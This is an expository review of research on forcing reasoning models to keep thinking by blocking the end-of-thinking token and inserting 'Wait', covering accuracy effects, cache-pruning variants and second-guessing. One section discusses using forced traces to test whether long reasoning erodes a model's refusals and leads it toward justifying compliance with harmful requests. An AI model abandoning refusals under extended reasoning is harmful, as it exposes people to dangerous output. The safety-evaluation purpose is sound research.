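# Forcing Language Models to Keep Reasoning: What It Does to Their Answers and Whether It Can Replace Naturally Long Reasoning

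## How reasoning models stop thinking and how the stop is overridden

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. The working, which researchers call the thinking trace, is ordinary text and can run to tens of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model ends the trace by producing a special end-of-thinking token, then writes its answer.

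A model ends its reasoning by generating an end-of-thinking token, which whoever controls the software that runs the model can block. The usual method is to replace the token with a word such as "Wait" and let the model continue. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *s1* to improve scores on hard math and science questions. Their term, "budget forcing", covers both forced continuation, which lengthens a trace by blocking its end, and truncation, which shortens a trace by inserting the end-of-thinking token early. Researchers can also use forced continuation to lengthen a model's reasoning at will and study what changes.

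### How the model comes to stop

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software samples one token according to those probabilities, or always takes the most likely one ("greedy" decoding), then adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz et al., 2025) describes this as a process with states and actions. At step t, the state is the prompt plus everything generated so far, (x₁, …, x_N, y₁, …, y_{t−1}). The action is the next token, y_t, and adding it to the end of the current state gives the next state.

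Forced continuation depends entirely on the fact that the model's state doesn't record where a token came from. The probabilities for what follows a "Wait" are the same whether the model sampled it or an experimenter typed it in the same position.

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) represents a whole response as x → z → y. The model, π, receives a prompt x, samples a trace z from π(· | x), and then samples an answer y from π(· | x, z). Because the answer depends on the trace, editing the trace can change the answer.

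Models learn when to stop thinking indirectly, through training, rather than from a rule written by developers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes this training for R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and a program scored them. Training then raised the probability of responses that beat their group's average and lowered the probability of the rest. The score gave equal weight to whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning sat between the proper opening and closing tags. Length was not part of the score, so the closing tag was rewarded wherever it fell in a response that scored well. Responses grew steadily longer during training, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in passages where the model went back over its own steps. Experimenters who insert "wait" are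 therefore using a word that such models already write, but putting it in an unusual place.

Other models learn to stop by imitation. Muennighoff and colleagues made s1-32B by training an existing 32-billion-parameter model to reproduce 1,000 reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model, each followed by its answer. When the training software cut examples off at 4,096 tokens, 74% of them lost their ending, so the model had few chances to learn that an answer follows a trace. It then averaged 20,721 thinking tokens per problem on AIME24, a set of 30 competition math problems, compared with 6,984 when it was trained on whole examples.

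A length cap in reinforcement learning pushes a model to stop sooner, because a response that hits the cap without answering receives no reward. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3.5-4B under a cap of about 4,000 tokens, then tested it on AIME problems with a limit of 64,000. It used 4,970 tokens on average, compared with 27,320 for the original model.

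The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes small Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models that, on a noticeable share of prompts, never ended their thinking and continued until the context window was full. The report suggests this may be because the models had too little reinforcement learning on their own outputs. The natural length of a trace, meaning the length at which the model ends it without outside intervention, therefore depends on training choices and may not be the right amount of thinking for the question.

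### The procedure step by step

Forced continuation runs as follows.

1. Give the model the prompt and sample tokens as usual.
2. Check each new token for the end-of-thinking token.
3. When it appears, block it. The software can delete the token after sampling, or set its probability to zero so that the sampler has to pick something else.
4. Append the continuation string, for example "Wait".
5. Resume sampling from the edited trace: the prompt, all the thinking so far, and the string.
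6. Return to step 2 until the number of insertions, or the number of tokens, reaches its target.
7. Let the next end-of-thinking token through.
8. Read the answer.

In Ghosal and colleagues' notation, the answer now comes from π(· | x, z₁, p, z₂, p, …, z_k), where p is the continuation string and each z is a stretch of the model's own thinking. They drop p from later formulas to save space, but it is worth keeping because it is the only part of the trace that the model did not write.

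Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, limit both the number of forced continuations (one to three in their tests) and the number of tokens (8,192 or 9,216). Once a run has used up its continuations, the next end-of-thinking token ends the reasoning. If the run reaches the token limit first, the software immediately inserts an end-of-thinking token. A run that began as forced continuation can therefore end in truncation, so a paper that reports only the number of forced continuations may be averaging runs that the model ended itself with runs that were cut off.

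Step 5 also has a practical problem. Muennighoff and colleagues found that scores could shift noticeably between runs even with greedy decoding and identical random seeds, and they list resuming an interrupted generation among the causes. Because of tiny numerical differences, two traces can be identical for thousands of tokens and then reach different answers. A changed answer after a single insertion is therefore weak evidence that the insertion caused the change. Repeated samples, or a control run that stops and resumes without any edit, would help separate the insertion's effect from this variation.

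### A worked example: the letters in "raspberry"

Muennighoff and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the question "How many r in raspberry?" Their model went through the word letter by letter. It counted the r's in first and seventh place but skipped the one in eighth, giving "y" as the eighth letter, and concluded that the word contains two r's rather than three.

At that point the model produced its end-of-thinking token. The software blocked it and appended "Wait". The model then suggested re-reading the question carefully, spelled out the whole word, counted the r's one by one, and got 3. This time the software let the end-of-thinking token through, and the model gave 3 as its final answer.

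The edit removed only the stop, so the faulty count and the sentence asserting the answer 2 were still in the context while the model counted again. The inserted "Wait" contained no information about letters, but it was a hint of an error, because in ordinary writing it usually comes just before an objection. The final response attributed the earlier error to a quick reading of the word. It did not mention an interruption and had no basis for doing so, because nothing in the context showed that "Wait" had been inserted.

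This example was chosen to show a correction, so we can't tell from it how often corrections happen. Across the AIME24 problems, forcing raised s1-32B's accuracy from 50% to 57%.

### Variants, and what each leaves in the context

The raspberry run fixed the number of insertions at one. Muennighoff and colleagues also tried two, four and six on AIME24. Ghosal and colleagues varied the number too, with no limit on length except the models' own maximum of about 32,000 tokens. Under this design, every question gets the same number of insertions, but the length of the reasoning differs because the model may think briefly or at length after each one. The final context contains one continuation string for each blocked stop.

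With a minimum length, the software blocks the end-of-thinking token only until the trace reaches that length. A trace that reaches it unaided stays as the model wrote it. Harder questions tend to produce longer traces, so many of them are unaffected and most insertions occur on easy questions. An average over the whole test set therefore mixes natural and forced traces in proportions that depend on difficulty.

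Forcing every trace to an exact length cuts some traces short and extends others. Ghosal and colleagues set targets from 256 to 16,384 tokens, appended "Wait" until a trace reached its target, and then closed it. A 256-token target cuts off a model that has barely begun a competition problem, while a 16,384-token target may force many restarts on an easy one. The two ends of a curve plotted against these targets therefore reflect different interventions, although the horizontal axis shows only token count.

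*Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026), a study of small reasoning models bidding in auctions, produces traces of exact lengths between 0 and 768 tokens without inserting any words. The software blocks the token that ends the whole output but not the end-of-thinking token, so a model can close its thinking before it reaches the set length and keep writing outside it. A short prompt then asks for the decision, and the software takes the most likely option letter. Because decoding is greedy, each shorter trace is the exact beginning of the longer ones. This is an advantage because a change of decision between 256 and 512 tokens has to come from the added text rather than from random variation between samples.

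Muennighoff and colleagues also tested suppression with no inserted string, in which the software ignores the end-of-thinking token and adds nothing. The model then generates every word in the trace, but the trace is still not an ordinary one, because at each blocked stop the sampler had to use a different token from the one it had picked. Ringel and colleagues instead replaced "Wait" with a new token that exists in no human text. They froze the model's weights and used reinforcement learning to adjust only the vector that represents this token, rewarding correct and properly formatted answers. The token is therefore optimized to make further thinking produce such answers, unlike a neutral request to keep thinking.

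The last variant reopens a trace after the model has finished. Zavidnyi and colleagues let their model write its final answer, then deleted the answer and the end-of-thinking token, appended "Wait" and resumed, up to four times. Aghajohari and colleagues cut each response at the first sign that the model was finalizing, appended "Wait" and regenerated from the edited text, up to 20 times. Deleting the formal answer can still leave the same answer in the reasoning. In their worked example, a geometry problem whose correct answer is 113, the retained trace already stated that answer before "Wait" was added. The model confirmed 113 after two restarts but ended on 15 after the third.

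An experimenter could instead leave the final answer in place and ask the model to think again. The model would then be responding to a challenge to its finished reply, so the experiment would resemble a conversation with a doubtful user more than a longer train of thought.

### On-policy and off-policy text

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to pick its next action. For a language model, the policy is its next-token probabilities. Text that the model sampled itself is on-policy, and text that someone else put into its trace is off-policy.

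The inserted "Wait" is clearly off-policy. The tokens after it are harder to classify, because the model samples them all itself but from a context it did not produce alone. Ringel and colleagues state formally that a forced response is not a standard sample from the model, since its distribution comes from the model and the forcing algorithm together.

A forced trace may be one the model would rarely produce on its own. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives the end-of-thinking token a probability of 0.9 at each of three points where the token is blocked. In ordinary sampling, the model would continue past any one of these points at most one time in ten, and it would continue with "Wait" even less often. It would continue past all three at most once in a thousand samples (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the probability were only 0.3 at each point, about a third of samples would continue past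 all three, though not all of them with "Wait". How artificial a forced trace is therefore depends partly on the probability of the end-of-thinking token when it is blocked, which anyone with the model's weights can record.

The content of inserted text can also affect a model's answer, and this effect can be mistaken for an effect of length. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning models interpret "some" and "or", shows one way to control for this. In one condition, the experimenters inserted a fixed sentence about the speaker's intent into the thinking block. In the control conditions, they inserted either a neutral sentence about careful reasoning or a sentence about strict logic. All three sentences were 26 tokens long, so if only the one about intent changes the model's interpretation, the change is due to its content. An experiment that only inserts "Wait" has no such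 control and can't separate the effect of the hint from the effect of the extra length.

### Other ways in which length comes to vary

Forced continuation is one of several routes to traces of different lengths, and the routes change different things.

| Source of the difference | What someone changes | Off-policy text in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Natural variation | Nothing | None |
| Instruction | The prompt | None, if the instruction stays in the prompt |
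| Provider's budget or effort setting | A parameter, whose workings may be hidden | Depends on how the provider built it |
| Truncation | The end of the trace | The end-of-thinking token, often with a sentence before it |
| Forced continuation | The point where the trace would have ended | The continuation string, if there is one |

Natural variation is the cleanest method in one respect, because the model writes the whole trace. *Entertain, then Cancel* draws eight samples per item and sorts them by length. The study describes this as changing only the number of thinking tokens, with weights and template held fixed. I would apply that description only to the setup, because the traces also differ in content. Muennighoff and colleagues encountered this problem when they resampled each AIME24 problem until the trace came in under a set limit. Looser limits, which allowed longer traces, gave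 lower accuracy. They hypothesize that short traces tend to be those where the model was on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. The method also requires many attempts, with an average of 655 tries per sample to stay under 3,500 tokens.

Instructions about length are easy to add but often have little effect. When Zavidnyi and colleagues began Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning trace with a sentence stating a budget of 4,000 tokens, the average trace length fell only from 27,300 to 23,400 tokens. A stated budget of 16,000 also produced an average of 23,400, so the number seems to have had almost no influence. In a separate test, moving the sentence to the user's message or the system prompt made little difference. Muennighoff and colleagues tried limiting the number of reasoning steps instead. When allowed more steps, their model wrote shorter ones, and the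 total length hardly changed.

Commercial models usually have a setting for reasoning effort, which may change more than the length of the reasoning. *Entertain, then Cancel* treats the effort levels of gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open models, as a change of mode because they also change the template or system prompt, and it bases its claims about length on other comparisons. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Qwen3's thinking budget works. When the trace reaches a threshold set by the user, the software stops it and inserts a sentence saying, in effect, that the user's time is limited and the model must now answer, followed by the end-of-thinking token. The report adds that the model gained the ability to answer from unfinished thinking after training on a mixture of responses with and without thinking, without being trained specifically to do so.

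That inserted sentence is also off-policy text, and it gives the user's limited time as a reason for stopping. This may be harmless when measuring a math score, but when measuring, say, how carefully a model weighs a risky request, the remark about time could itself affect the result, apart from any effect of stopping early.

### Who can edit a trace

Forced continuation requires the ability to edit the model's thinking trace. The experimenter has to remove the end-of-thinking token and have the model resume from the edited text inside the same thinking block. Anyone who runs a model from downloadable weights can do this, and so can a company working on its own models. A customer using a provider's API can do it only if the API exposes the raw trace and accepts an edited version.

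An effort setting does not let a user block a model's attempt to stop or edit its reasoning trace. *Thinking Inertia* (October 2026), a study of models that keep thinking after being told not to, switched GPT-5.4's reasoning effort between "high" and "none", and Gemini 3 Flash's between "high" and "minimal". Comparing these settings does not show what either model would have written after a blocked stop. It also does not establish that every leading provider refuses edited traces in late 2026. That depends on each provider's current terms and interface, which may differ between ordinary customers and outside researchers with special access.

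The forcing experiments described above all used small models with open weights. Muennighoff et al. used s1-32B. Ghosal et al., Ringel et al. and Aghajohari et al. used distilled versions of R1, which are smaller models, of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained to imitate the full R1. Zavidnyi et al. used models of roughly two to four billion parameters.

The size of these models is one reason for caution in applying the results to the strongest commercial systems, but I think how they learned to stop matters at least as much. s1-32B and the R1 distillations learned to stop by imitating other models' traces. In a model that has gone through extensive reinforcement learning on its own outputs, the placement of the end-of-thinking token may depend more on whether further thinking would help, so overriding it could have a different effect. Muennighoff and colleagues left open how forcing would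 work on a model trained by reinforcement learning.

### Why alignment researchers vary length

Alignment research studies whether a model acts as its developers and users intend, for example by refusing dangerous requests, ignoring instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, or accepting being shut down. A model may pass a test of this behavior with 500 tokens of thinking and then be deployed on tasks where it writes 50,000. The extra reasoning could help the model recognize a harmful request, but it could also lead the model away from its original instructions or toward a justification for complying. Testing at a single length cannot show which effect occurs.

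Waiting for long traces to occur naturally is slow, and the prompts that produce them are likely to be unusual. A simple harmful request may produce a short trace nearly every time. Forced continuation produces a long trace for any prompt, with modest extra compute. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gives some support for using these forced traces in place of natural ones, since it finds that one 32-billion-parameter model loses accuracy at similar rates in both. But a word that prompts a model to doubt its last conclusion might well affect a refusal differently from a correct answer to a problem.

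If a model gives up a refusal after 20,000 tokens of forced thinking, would it also have done so after 20,000 tokens of uninterrupted thinking? If the answer varies by behavior, how could a researcher who has only the forced traces tell whether a given behavior would have been the same without forcing?

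## Benchmark experiments: when forced continuation helps and when it hurts

Forced continuation became popular because it seemed to raise test scores, but later experiments cast doubt on that gain. Nearly all of these experiments used math, science or coding questions, where a program can check the answers. They show how much forcing it takes to make a model's work worse, which anyone who wants to use forced traces for other purposes needs to know.

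### A gain of two problems

In the best-known result, Muennighoff and colleagues reported that forcing s1-32B to keep reasoning raised its AIME 2024 score from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two problems (from 15 to 17 out of 30). If we treat each problem as an independent draw, either score has a standard error of about 9 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) for the 50% score), which is larger than the gain.

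Both runs used the same problems, so a more sensitive test would count only the problems whose outcome changed. Suppose forcing corrected two wrong answers and changed nothing else. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, both would help one time in four. The evidence would be even weaker if forcing also broke some correct answers and corrected enough extra wrong ones to leave the same net gain. The paper's own error bars also suggest that small gains are weak evidence. A model trained on 59,000 examples beat the 1,000-example model by 3.3 points on AIME 2024, and the 95% interval for that difference ran from 13.3 points worse to 20 points better.

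The AIME 2025 results somewhat strengthen the case for forcing. s1-32B solved 8 problems without forcing, and 9, 10 and 11 with one, two and four insertions of "Wait". Across the two exams, four insertions brought a net gain of five problems out of 60. If no correct answer became wrong, luck alone would produce this gain about 3% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since some correct answers may have become wrong and four insertions was the best of several settings.

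The forcing was also mild. The run that scored 57% averaged 7,320 thinking tokens per problem, about 5% more than the 6,984 the model used when it stopped by itself. Accuracy leveled off at six insertions, and Muennighoff and colleagues warn that blocking the end of thinking too often can send the model into repetitive loops.

### Accuracy rises, then falls

Ghosal and colleagues extended forced reasoning much further. They tested three distilled versions of R1, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, on AIME 2024, MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and GSM8K (1,320 grade-school word problems). In their main setup, they set the number of "Wait" insertions and plotted accuracy against the average number of thinking tokens.

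On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 82.2% without forcing, using 385 tokens on average. A little forcing raised the score to a peak of 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, or about 67 more correct answers. A lot of forcing lowered it to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens, or about 157 fewer correct answers than without forcing. The standard error for a benchmark of this size is about one point, so both the rise and the fall are far too large to be noise.

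The same model gained less on MATH-500, where its natural traces were already longer. Without forcing, it averaged 2,657 tokens and scored 83.2%. Forcing it to 4,983 tokens added 1.5 points, which is within the noise for 500 questions. Forcing it to 16,109 tokens lowered its score to 78.3%. Ghosal and colleagues describe the same rise and fall for every combination of model and benchmark.

When they instead held every trace to an exact length, accuracy fell much more steeply as the target length increased. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, their recommended method, described in the next part, scored about 22 points higher than the "Wait" runs and about 47 points higher than the exact-length runs. The exact-length runs therefore scored roughly 25 points below the "Wait" runs while using a similar number of tokens.

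Token count alone can't explain a gap of that size. A high exact target forces many restarts on easy questions and can cut a trace off in the middle of a recalculation. Setting only a minimum length again gave lower accuracy when the minimum was high.

### Would fresh attempts be a better use of the tokens?

Ghosal and colleagues recommend parallel sampling, which divides the token budget among several independent traces and returns the most common answer. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a budget of 16,000 tokens is enough for about 40 traces of natural length. Parallel sampling raised accuracy by 10.1 points over a single unforced trace, while using the same budget for repeated "Wait" insertions lowered it by 11.8 points.

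This comparison is convincing as practical advice on how to use a token budget. It is a lopsided measure of what longer thinking does, because the parallel arm takes a vote over 40 traces while the forced arm is scored on the last answer of one long trace. Each of the 40 traces is unforced and is right about 82% of the time. Any improvement beyond that comes from combining them, since scattered errors rarely outvote a correct answer that most traces share.

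A fairer comparison would use voting for both methods. The same 16,000 tokens would cover about 14 traces forced to 1,100 tokens, the length at which this model did best, and each would be right about 87% of the time before voting. Whether 14 more accurate traces beat 40 ordinary ones depends on how often the forced traces contain the same mistake. An experimenter could also take a vote among the answers given at successive stops within one forced trace, though these are far from independent.

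*The Sequential Edge* reaches the opposite conclusion about sequential reasoning. It compares independent chains with chains that build on earlier attempts, using five open models, three benchmarks and equal compute. The sequential chains did better in 95.6% of configurations, by as much as 46.7%. Both results can hold, because asking a model to refine an earlier attempt differs from reopening its trace with one word. Together they suggest that the problem with forced continuation is how it extends the reasoning, and that sequential reasoning itself may be fine.

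Muennighoff and colleagues also argued for sequential reasoning because a vote among up to 64 samples from the original Qwen model never matched s1-32B. But only s1-32B had received extra training on reasoning traces, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of thinking longer.

### Better measurements of the same intervention

With only 30 problems, a score based on one run per problem depends heavily on chance. Aghajohari and colleagues approximate the variance of a benchmark score as p(1 − p)/(Qk), where p is the accuracy, Q the number of problems and k the number of samples per problem. For an accuracy of 50% on 30 problems, one sample per problem gives the 9-point standard error above, and 128 samples per problem reduce it to about 0.8 points. Taking more samples makes it possible to measure precisely whether forcing helps on those 30 problems, but it doesn't make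 them representative of mathematics in general.

Aghajohari and colleagues tested forced continuation as a baseline for their own method, using 128 samples and a limit of 32,000 tokens. For the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation on AIME 2024, more restarts lengthened the average trace from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens, while accuracy fell steadily. Their results for three model sizes, in percent correct without and with forcing, were as follows.

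| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distillation, 1.5B | 29.3 → 24.6 | 23.6 → 19.9 | 33.9 → 33.4 | 19.2 → 17.7 |
| R1 distillation, 7B | 54.4 → 50.1 | 40.5 → 35.1 | 50.7 → 47.8 | 37.9 → 36.6 |
| R1 distillation, 14B | 68.9 → 70.2 | 52.8 → 52.6 | 55.6 → 56.8 | 51.5 → 51.9 |

Forcing lowered the two smaller models' accuracy on all four benchmarks. The largest model gained slightly on three and was level on the fourth. Aghajohari and colleagues conclude that such methods are not applicable to reasoning models like the R1 distillations, but that is too strong for the 14-billion-parameter model (bottom row), whose accuracy barely changed.

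These figures are also hard to reconcile with the early rise that Ghosal and colleagues saw for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024. The steady decline is the more credible result for that benchmark because it was measured with more samples. It doesn't cast doubt on the GSM8K rise, which was measured on 1,320 questions.

If forcing wastes effort on questions the model has already settled, it might work better when applied only to the others. Nogueira, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this on AIME 2025 in *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Every 1,000 tokens, their software appended the opening words of a final answer, let the model complete it, and recorded the lowest probability the model gave to any token of that answer as a certainty score. A three-digit answer with one digit at 0.7 therefore scored at most 0.7, however sure the model was of the other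 digits. When the model tried to stop, the software allowed it if the score was above a threshold, typically 0.99. Otherwise, the software inserted "Wait" and the model had to continue until the score passed the threshold or it reached the token limit.

This targeted forcing helped little. A 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation roughly matched its ordinary accuracy, and a 70-billion-parameter one could do worse. Nogueira and colleagues report these outcomes without scores, so the size of the loss is unknown. The result is still informative because a second look should have helped most when certainty was low.

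Their other measurements suggest why it had so little effect. They tracked how many problems each model answered correctly as its reasoning grew, up to 32,000 tokens. The 14-billion-parameter model reached most of its correct answers within about 10,000 tokens and very few after 25,000. The 70-billion-parameter model leveled off at about 20,000. When either model was still undecided after a long trace, the problem was usually one it could not solve.

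In *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, an ICLR 2026 blog post, Taveekitworachai and Patipanatakul asked whether forcing also works with other model families, models without reasoning training, and other inserted words. They report that it helps in some cases but not in others.

### Outside mathematics

Inserting "Wait" once raised s1-32B's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, from 56.6% to 59.6%, or six more correct answers. Inserting it twice gave the same score, and inserting it four times gave 58.6%. One of the three points gained may not come from extra thinking. When Muennighoff and colleagues only capped the model's thinking at around 30,000 tokens, without inserting "Wait", it scored 57.6%, because the cap made runs that were stuck in a loop give their best guess.

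That effect can be very large when the token limit is tight. Zavidnyi and colleagues gave the original Qwen3.5-4B about 4,100 tokens per GPQA question. Without intervention, the model usually ran out of tokens before answering and scored 4%. It scored 60% when the software ended its thinking and prompted it for an answer. A gain reported as "budget forcing" may therefore come from making models stop thinking and answer.

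For the R1 distillations in the table above, the effects on science and coding were in the same direction as on AIME but mostly smaller. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 4.7 points on AIME 2024 and half a point on GPQA. This may be partly because GPQA is multiple-choice, so a model that guesses among the four options is right a quarter of the time, whereas an AIME answer can be any of a thousand integers.

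In machine translation, inserting a single "wait" after the model's own stopping point consistently lowers quality. One possible reason is that a finished translation often has no definite error for a second look to find, as a miscounted letter would be, so a model that has to keep revising may replace good choices with worse ones. Deciding whether to refuse a request is more like translation than counting in this respect, so the evidence from translation may be a better guide than the evidence from math to how forcing affects refusals. Confirming this would require measuring refusals directly.

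### Keeping long forced runs stable

In *Thinking Long, but Short*, Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to force many more rounds of thinking without the decline. They suspected that the decline happens because the model has to attend to a growing number of revisions, some of which contradict each other.

Their method, Min-Seek, removes entries from the model's cache. The cache stores numbers called keys and values for each token in the context, and the model uses them to generate each new token. Ordinary forcing keeps the whole cache, while Min-Seek keeps only the entries for the question, the first stretch of thinking and the shortest forced round so far. The model can no longer use a deleted round directly, although a later round may have carried its useful content forward.

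In the paper's example, the model first thinks for 400 tokens. The first forced round takes another 400, and the software stores it. The second takes 300, so it replaces the first. The third takes 400, so the software discards it. The fourth takes 250 and replaces the second. When the fifth round begins, the model has written 1,750 tokens of thinking, but its context contains only 650 of them.

Min-Seek chooses the shortest round because wrong reasoning tends to run longer. It also renumbers the positions of the remaining tokens consecutively, which keeps the question from getting farther away as reasoning continues and lets the total amount of thinking exceed the model's maximum context length.

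Metel and colleagues tested the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter R1 distillations on five sets of questions: AIME 2024, the AMC math competition, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects from biology to psychology. They divided each accuracy by the same model's accuracy without forcing and averaged the five ratios, so 1.0 means no change on average.

Plain forcing peaked at two insertions for both models, at 1.069 for the smaller and 1.090 for the larger. With Min-Seek, the smaller model stayed between 1.076 and 1.148 from six insertions onward and settled at 1.137 with 100 or more. The larger model scored at least 0.045 higher with Min-Seek than with plain forcing at every setting, and remained above 1.095 with 100 or more insertions. Min-Seek was also faster because the model had less to process. At 10 and 20 insertions, plain forcing took on average 44% longer than Min-Seek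 for the larger model and 29% longer for the smaller one.

Min-Seek stabilizes long forced runs, at least on these two models. The exact size of the improvement is less certain, because Metel and colleagues ran each question only once per setting and AIME's 30 problems count as much in the average as the thousands in MMLU-Pro. If the small model solves 9 AIME problems unforced, about what Aghajohari and colleagues measured, one more correct answer raises the five-benchmark average by 0.022. Three lucky answers would nearly account for plain forcing's peak of 1.069. Min-Seek's steadiness across settings is better evidence than any single point on its curve. Metel and colleagues also used a different ending for each model, and such tuning tends to favor the tuned method. The larger model completed a final round before answering, and the smaller one answered at once.

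Results from Delethink, the main method of Aghajohari and colleagues, support the same diagnosis. Delethink pauses the model after every few thousand tokens, deletes everything except the question, the opening of the trace and the most recent stretch, and lets the model continue. The model can still end its thinking on its own. Without any additional training, this raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 29.3% to 37.2% on AIME 2024, where forced continuation had lowered it to 24.6%. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 54.4% to 64.1%. These models can evidently benefit from more thinking when old text doesn't accumulate in their context and they can stop on their own.

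But neither method yields a good replacement for a naturally long trace. After 100 insertions under Min-Seek, the model's context holds only its first thoughts and one short revision when it answers, whereas a model that has written 50,000 tokens without being forced still has all of them in its context. If a long trace weakens a refusal because arguments for complying accumulate in the context, Min-Seek would delete most of those arguments and could hide the effect.

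### What separates gains from losses

Whether forcing helps depends largely on whether the model was stopping too early, and that depends on its training. A week after s1, Muennighoff and colleagues released s1.1, which they trained in the same way on the same 1,000 questions, but with reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1 instead of Gemini's. Without forcing, s1.1 solved 17 problems on AIME 2024 and 15 on AIME 2025. Inserting "Wait" once or twice changed neither number, though two insertions added one point on MATH-500 and three on GPQA. The better traces thus raised the AIME 2024 score by at least as much as forcing had raised s1's, and the AIME 2025 score by more. One plausible explanation for why forcing added nothing on AIME is that R1's traces contain more checking, so s1.1 had already done the checking that a "Wait" would have prompted.

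A model can also stop early because its training penalized long responses, and forcing it to continue then recovers at most part of the loss. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-4B under a cap of about 4,000 tokens. When both models could use up to 64,000 tokens, this version scored lower than the original by about 30 points on AIME, 9 on GPQA and 9 on LiveCodeBench. Inserting "Wait" up to four times recovered nothing on AIME, 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench.

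Zavidnyi and colleagues infer that the training compressed the model's reasoning rather than merely teaching it to stop sooner. The AIME result is consistent with that inference but doesn't establish it. Four insertions added only about 2,600 tokens to traces of roughly 5,000, while the original model averaged more than 27,000 on the same problems and did better. The experiment therefore can't show what 20,000 more tokens of thinking would have done.

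Difficulty also matters, mainly because it affects how long the model reasons without forcing. Light forcing raised the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation's accuracy by five points on GSM8K, where it normally stops after 385 tokens. The gain was small on MATH-500, and forcing only lowered accuracy on AIME, where the model normally writes about 17,000 tokens. But heavy forcing did the most damage on the easy questions. At around 16,000 tokens, accuracy was 12 points below the unforced level on GSM8K and 5 points below it on MATH-500. That is more than 40 times the natural length on GSM8K but only six times the natural length on MATH-500. The multiple of a trace's natural length may therefore predict the damage better than the raw number of tokens. The evidence comes from one small model and two benchmarks, but an experiment that varied the multiple directly would be easy to run.

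The benefit also depends on the number of insertions. Results were best at two insertions for Metel and colleagues' models and at four for s1-32B, and no experiment with plain forcing found a benefit that kept growing after that. Between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, larger models are somewhat less prone to harm from forcing, but forcing could still harm a 70-billion-parameter model.

Finally, the model needs enough tokens to finish. When Zavidnyi and colleagues applied forcing under a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the capped model's accuracy fell by 36 points on AIME and 51 on GPQA. The main cause is probably unfinished runs rather than worse reasoning. Each insertion deletes the finished answer, so under a tight limit many runs would end without a new one and be marked wrong. Instructions to think longer can cause the same problem. When Muennighoff and colleagues told their model it could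 use up to 512 reasoning steps, 12 of the 30 AIME responses exceeded the context window and accuracy dropped sharply.

All of these conditions apply when an experimenter forces a model to think longer about a harmful request. Models often reason only briefly about such requests, so even a modest token target can be many times the natural length. A simple control is to run the same model on an ordinary benchmark with the same number of insertions and a similar multiple of natural length. If the model can no longer do grade-school arithmetic reliably under those conditions, a change in its refusals may be part of the same breakdown.

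## What happens inside forced traces: switching, repetition and drift

An accuracy score measures only the final answer, so it can't show whether a forced model checked its work, changed its answer or repeated what it had already written. Researchers have reported four side effects of forcing: the model may doubt correct steps (second-guessing), change its answer, repeat itself or drift away from the question. Models do at least the first three without forcing, so the important measure for each effect is how much forcing increases it.

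### Second-guessing

The simplest measure counts words of doubt. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), a study of how to shorten reasoning, counts a paragraph as doubtful if its first sentence contains one of 13 markers such as "Wait", "Hmm" or "But". Such counts miss doubt expressed in other ways. In one example, banning the markers led the model to check its work in Chinese.

The counts also depend heavily on training. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. Of 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from a model that didn't use the word, 17 still almost never wrote it. One version of OLMo-3, which had picked up the word before reinforcement learning, wrote it about 12.7 times per 1,000 tokens.

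Another approach is to have a grader label whether a passage revises an earlier step, but automated graders can be badly wrong. Kou and colleagues compared sentences from OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning. A human panel found that the share of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9%, while one language model labeling the same sentences found that it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%.

Kou and colleagues tested whether an inserted word causes second-guessing by adding one right after a correct step and letting OLMo-3 continue. At the end of reinforcement learning, the model revised the correct step 20.8% of the time after "Wait", 5.5% after the neutral "Next" and 6.7% when nothing was inserted. "Hold on" had about the same effect as "Wait". Before reinforcement learning, the model revised the step 11.7% of the time after "Wait" and 5.0% after "Next".

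These labels also came from a language model, and labels from a second model showed a gap of about 5 points instead of more than 15. The experiment therefore suggests that an inserted "Wait" can make a model revise correct work, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment also inserted "Wait" in the middle of the reasoning rather than where the model had tried to stop.

Models often express doubt without being forced to keep reasoning. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), which compares reasoning models with ordinary ones, found self-correction in roughly 21–55% of the reasoning models' responses and expressions of uncertainty in 25–85%. Much of this doubt is harmless. In 1,000 traces from the small model Qwen3-1.7B, Vitenko found that the model had reached the right answer before 42.6% of its doubtful paragraphs, and that the check left that answer unchanged 97% of the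 time.

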